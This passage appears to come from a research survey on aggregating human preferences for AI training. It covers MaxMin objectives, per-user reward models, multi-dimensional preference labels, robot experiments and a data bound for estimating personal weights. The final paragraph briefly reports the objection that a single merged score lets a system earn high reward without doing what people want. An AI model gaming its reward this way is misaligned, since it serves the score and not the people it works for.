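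The same problem affects rules that protect groups. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a MaxMin objective, which trains a model to raise the reward of whichever group does worst. If one group cares only about equality and another only about order, this objective ranks alternating between A and B above C because each group averages 5, even though each group gets nothing half the time.

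Developers can also avoid a shared rule by giving each group or person a separate reward. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use personal rewards, including training a language model for each user, steering a shared model as it writes, and having a shared model write several responses and picking the one with the highest reward for that user. For cases where everyone must receive the same output, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the personal reward models as potential jurors instead of pooling them into one score. It builds them with LoRe's method, so each juror's weights must still add up to 1.

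Separate scores work best when people judge each dimension separately. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that people can prefer an image overall for its beauty even when it matches the request less well than its rival. Training an image generator on that overall label then teaches it to match requests less closely. Training a separate model for each dimension does not help if they all learn from the overall winner. Jang and colleagues instead record a win, loss or tie on every dimension. They report that this method gives better results than standard training even when it uses 18 per cent of the data for one image generator and 3 per cent for another. Such labels would also prevent the error in which a reward model trained only on trade-offs learns to score order as something people dislike.

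Torne and colleagues let people name the dimensions. Annotators watched pairs of robot attempts at tasks such as folding shorts or setting a table, and compared them on qualities such as speed and carefulness. The robot's controller then learned to aim for a high score on each quality without merging them. Across four real and two simulated tasks, it did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall preferences. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a part on the right-hand peg quickly. The initial data contained only fast attempts on the left peg and slow attempts on the right, but the controller could still do the task. A system can therefore sometimes combine qualities that trade off in its training data, although speed and position are much easier to judge than equality and order.

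### The case for a single score

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that personal weights take a lot of data to estimate. Suppose people's weights on equality vary around the population average with a variance of τ². A developer who gives everyone the average weight makes an average squared error of τ². The alternative is to estimate each person's weight from n choices between responses that differ by one unit of equality. A choice with probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information about the weight, which is at most ¼, so the squared error of an unbiased estimate is at least about 4/n. The personal estimate can therefore be better only if

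n > 4/τ².

If weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, this requires more than 16 choices, or more than 64 if the responses differ by only half a unit. Pulling each person's estimate towards the average reduces the error, but with few choices it also removes most of that person's difference from the average.

Models with many adjustable weights can also memorise their training data. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 per cent of new ones, which was worse than the original single score. With one dimension, LoRe did nearly as well as the single score.

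Extra scores may add little when they measure almost the same thing. Eldagla and colleagues built directions for eleven concepts and found only about 3.5 dimensions' worth of distinct information in them. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Scores for equality and order might overlap just as much if an embedding mainly encodes whether a response sounds responsible.

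A single score is also a simpler training target, because the language model only has to raise one number and nobody has to set weights or minimum levels for each user. Torne and colleagues object that merging everything into one number makes it easier for a system to earn a high reward without doing what people want. Their robot results support keeping the dimensions separate when annotators can judge each one. When annotators only make overall choices between chatbot responses, as in PRISM and Community Alignment, giving each person their own weights has so far improved accuracy only a little.
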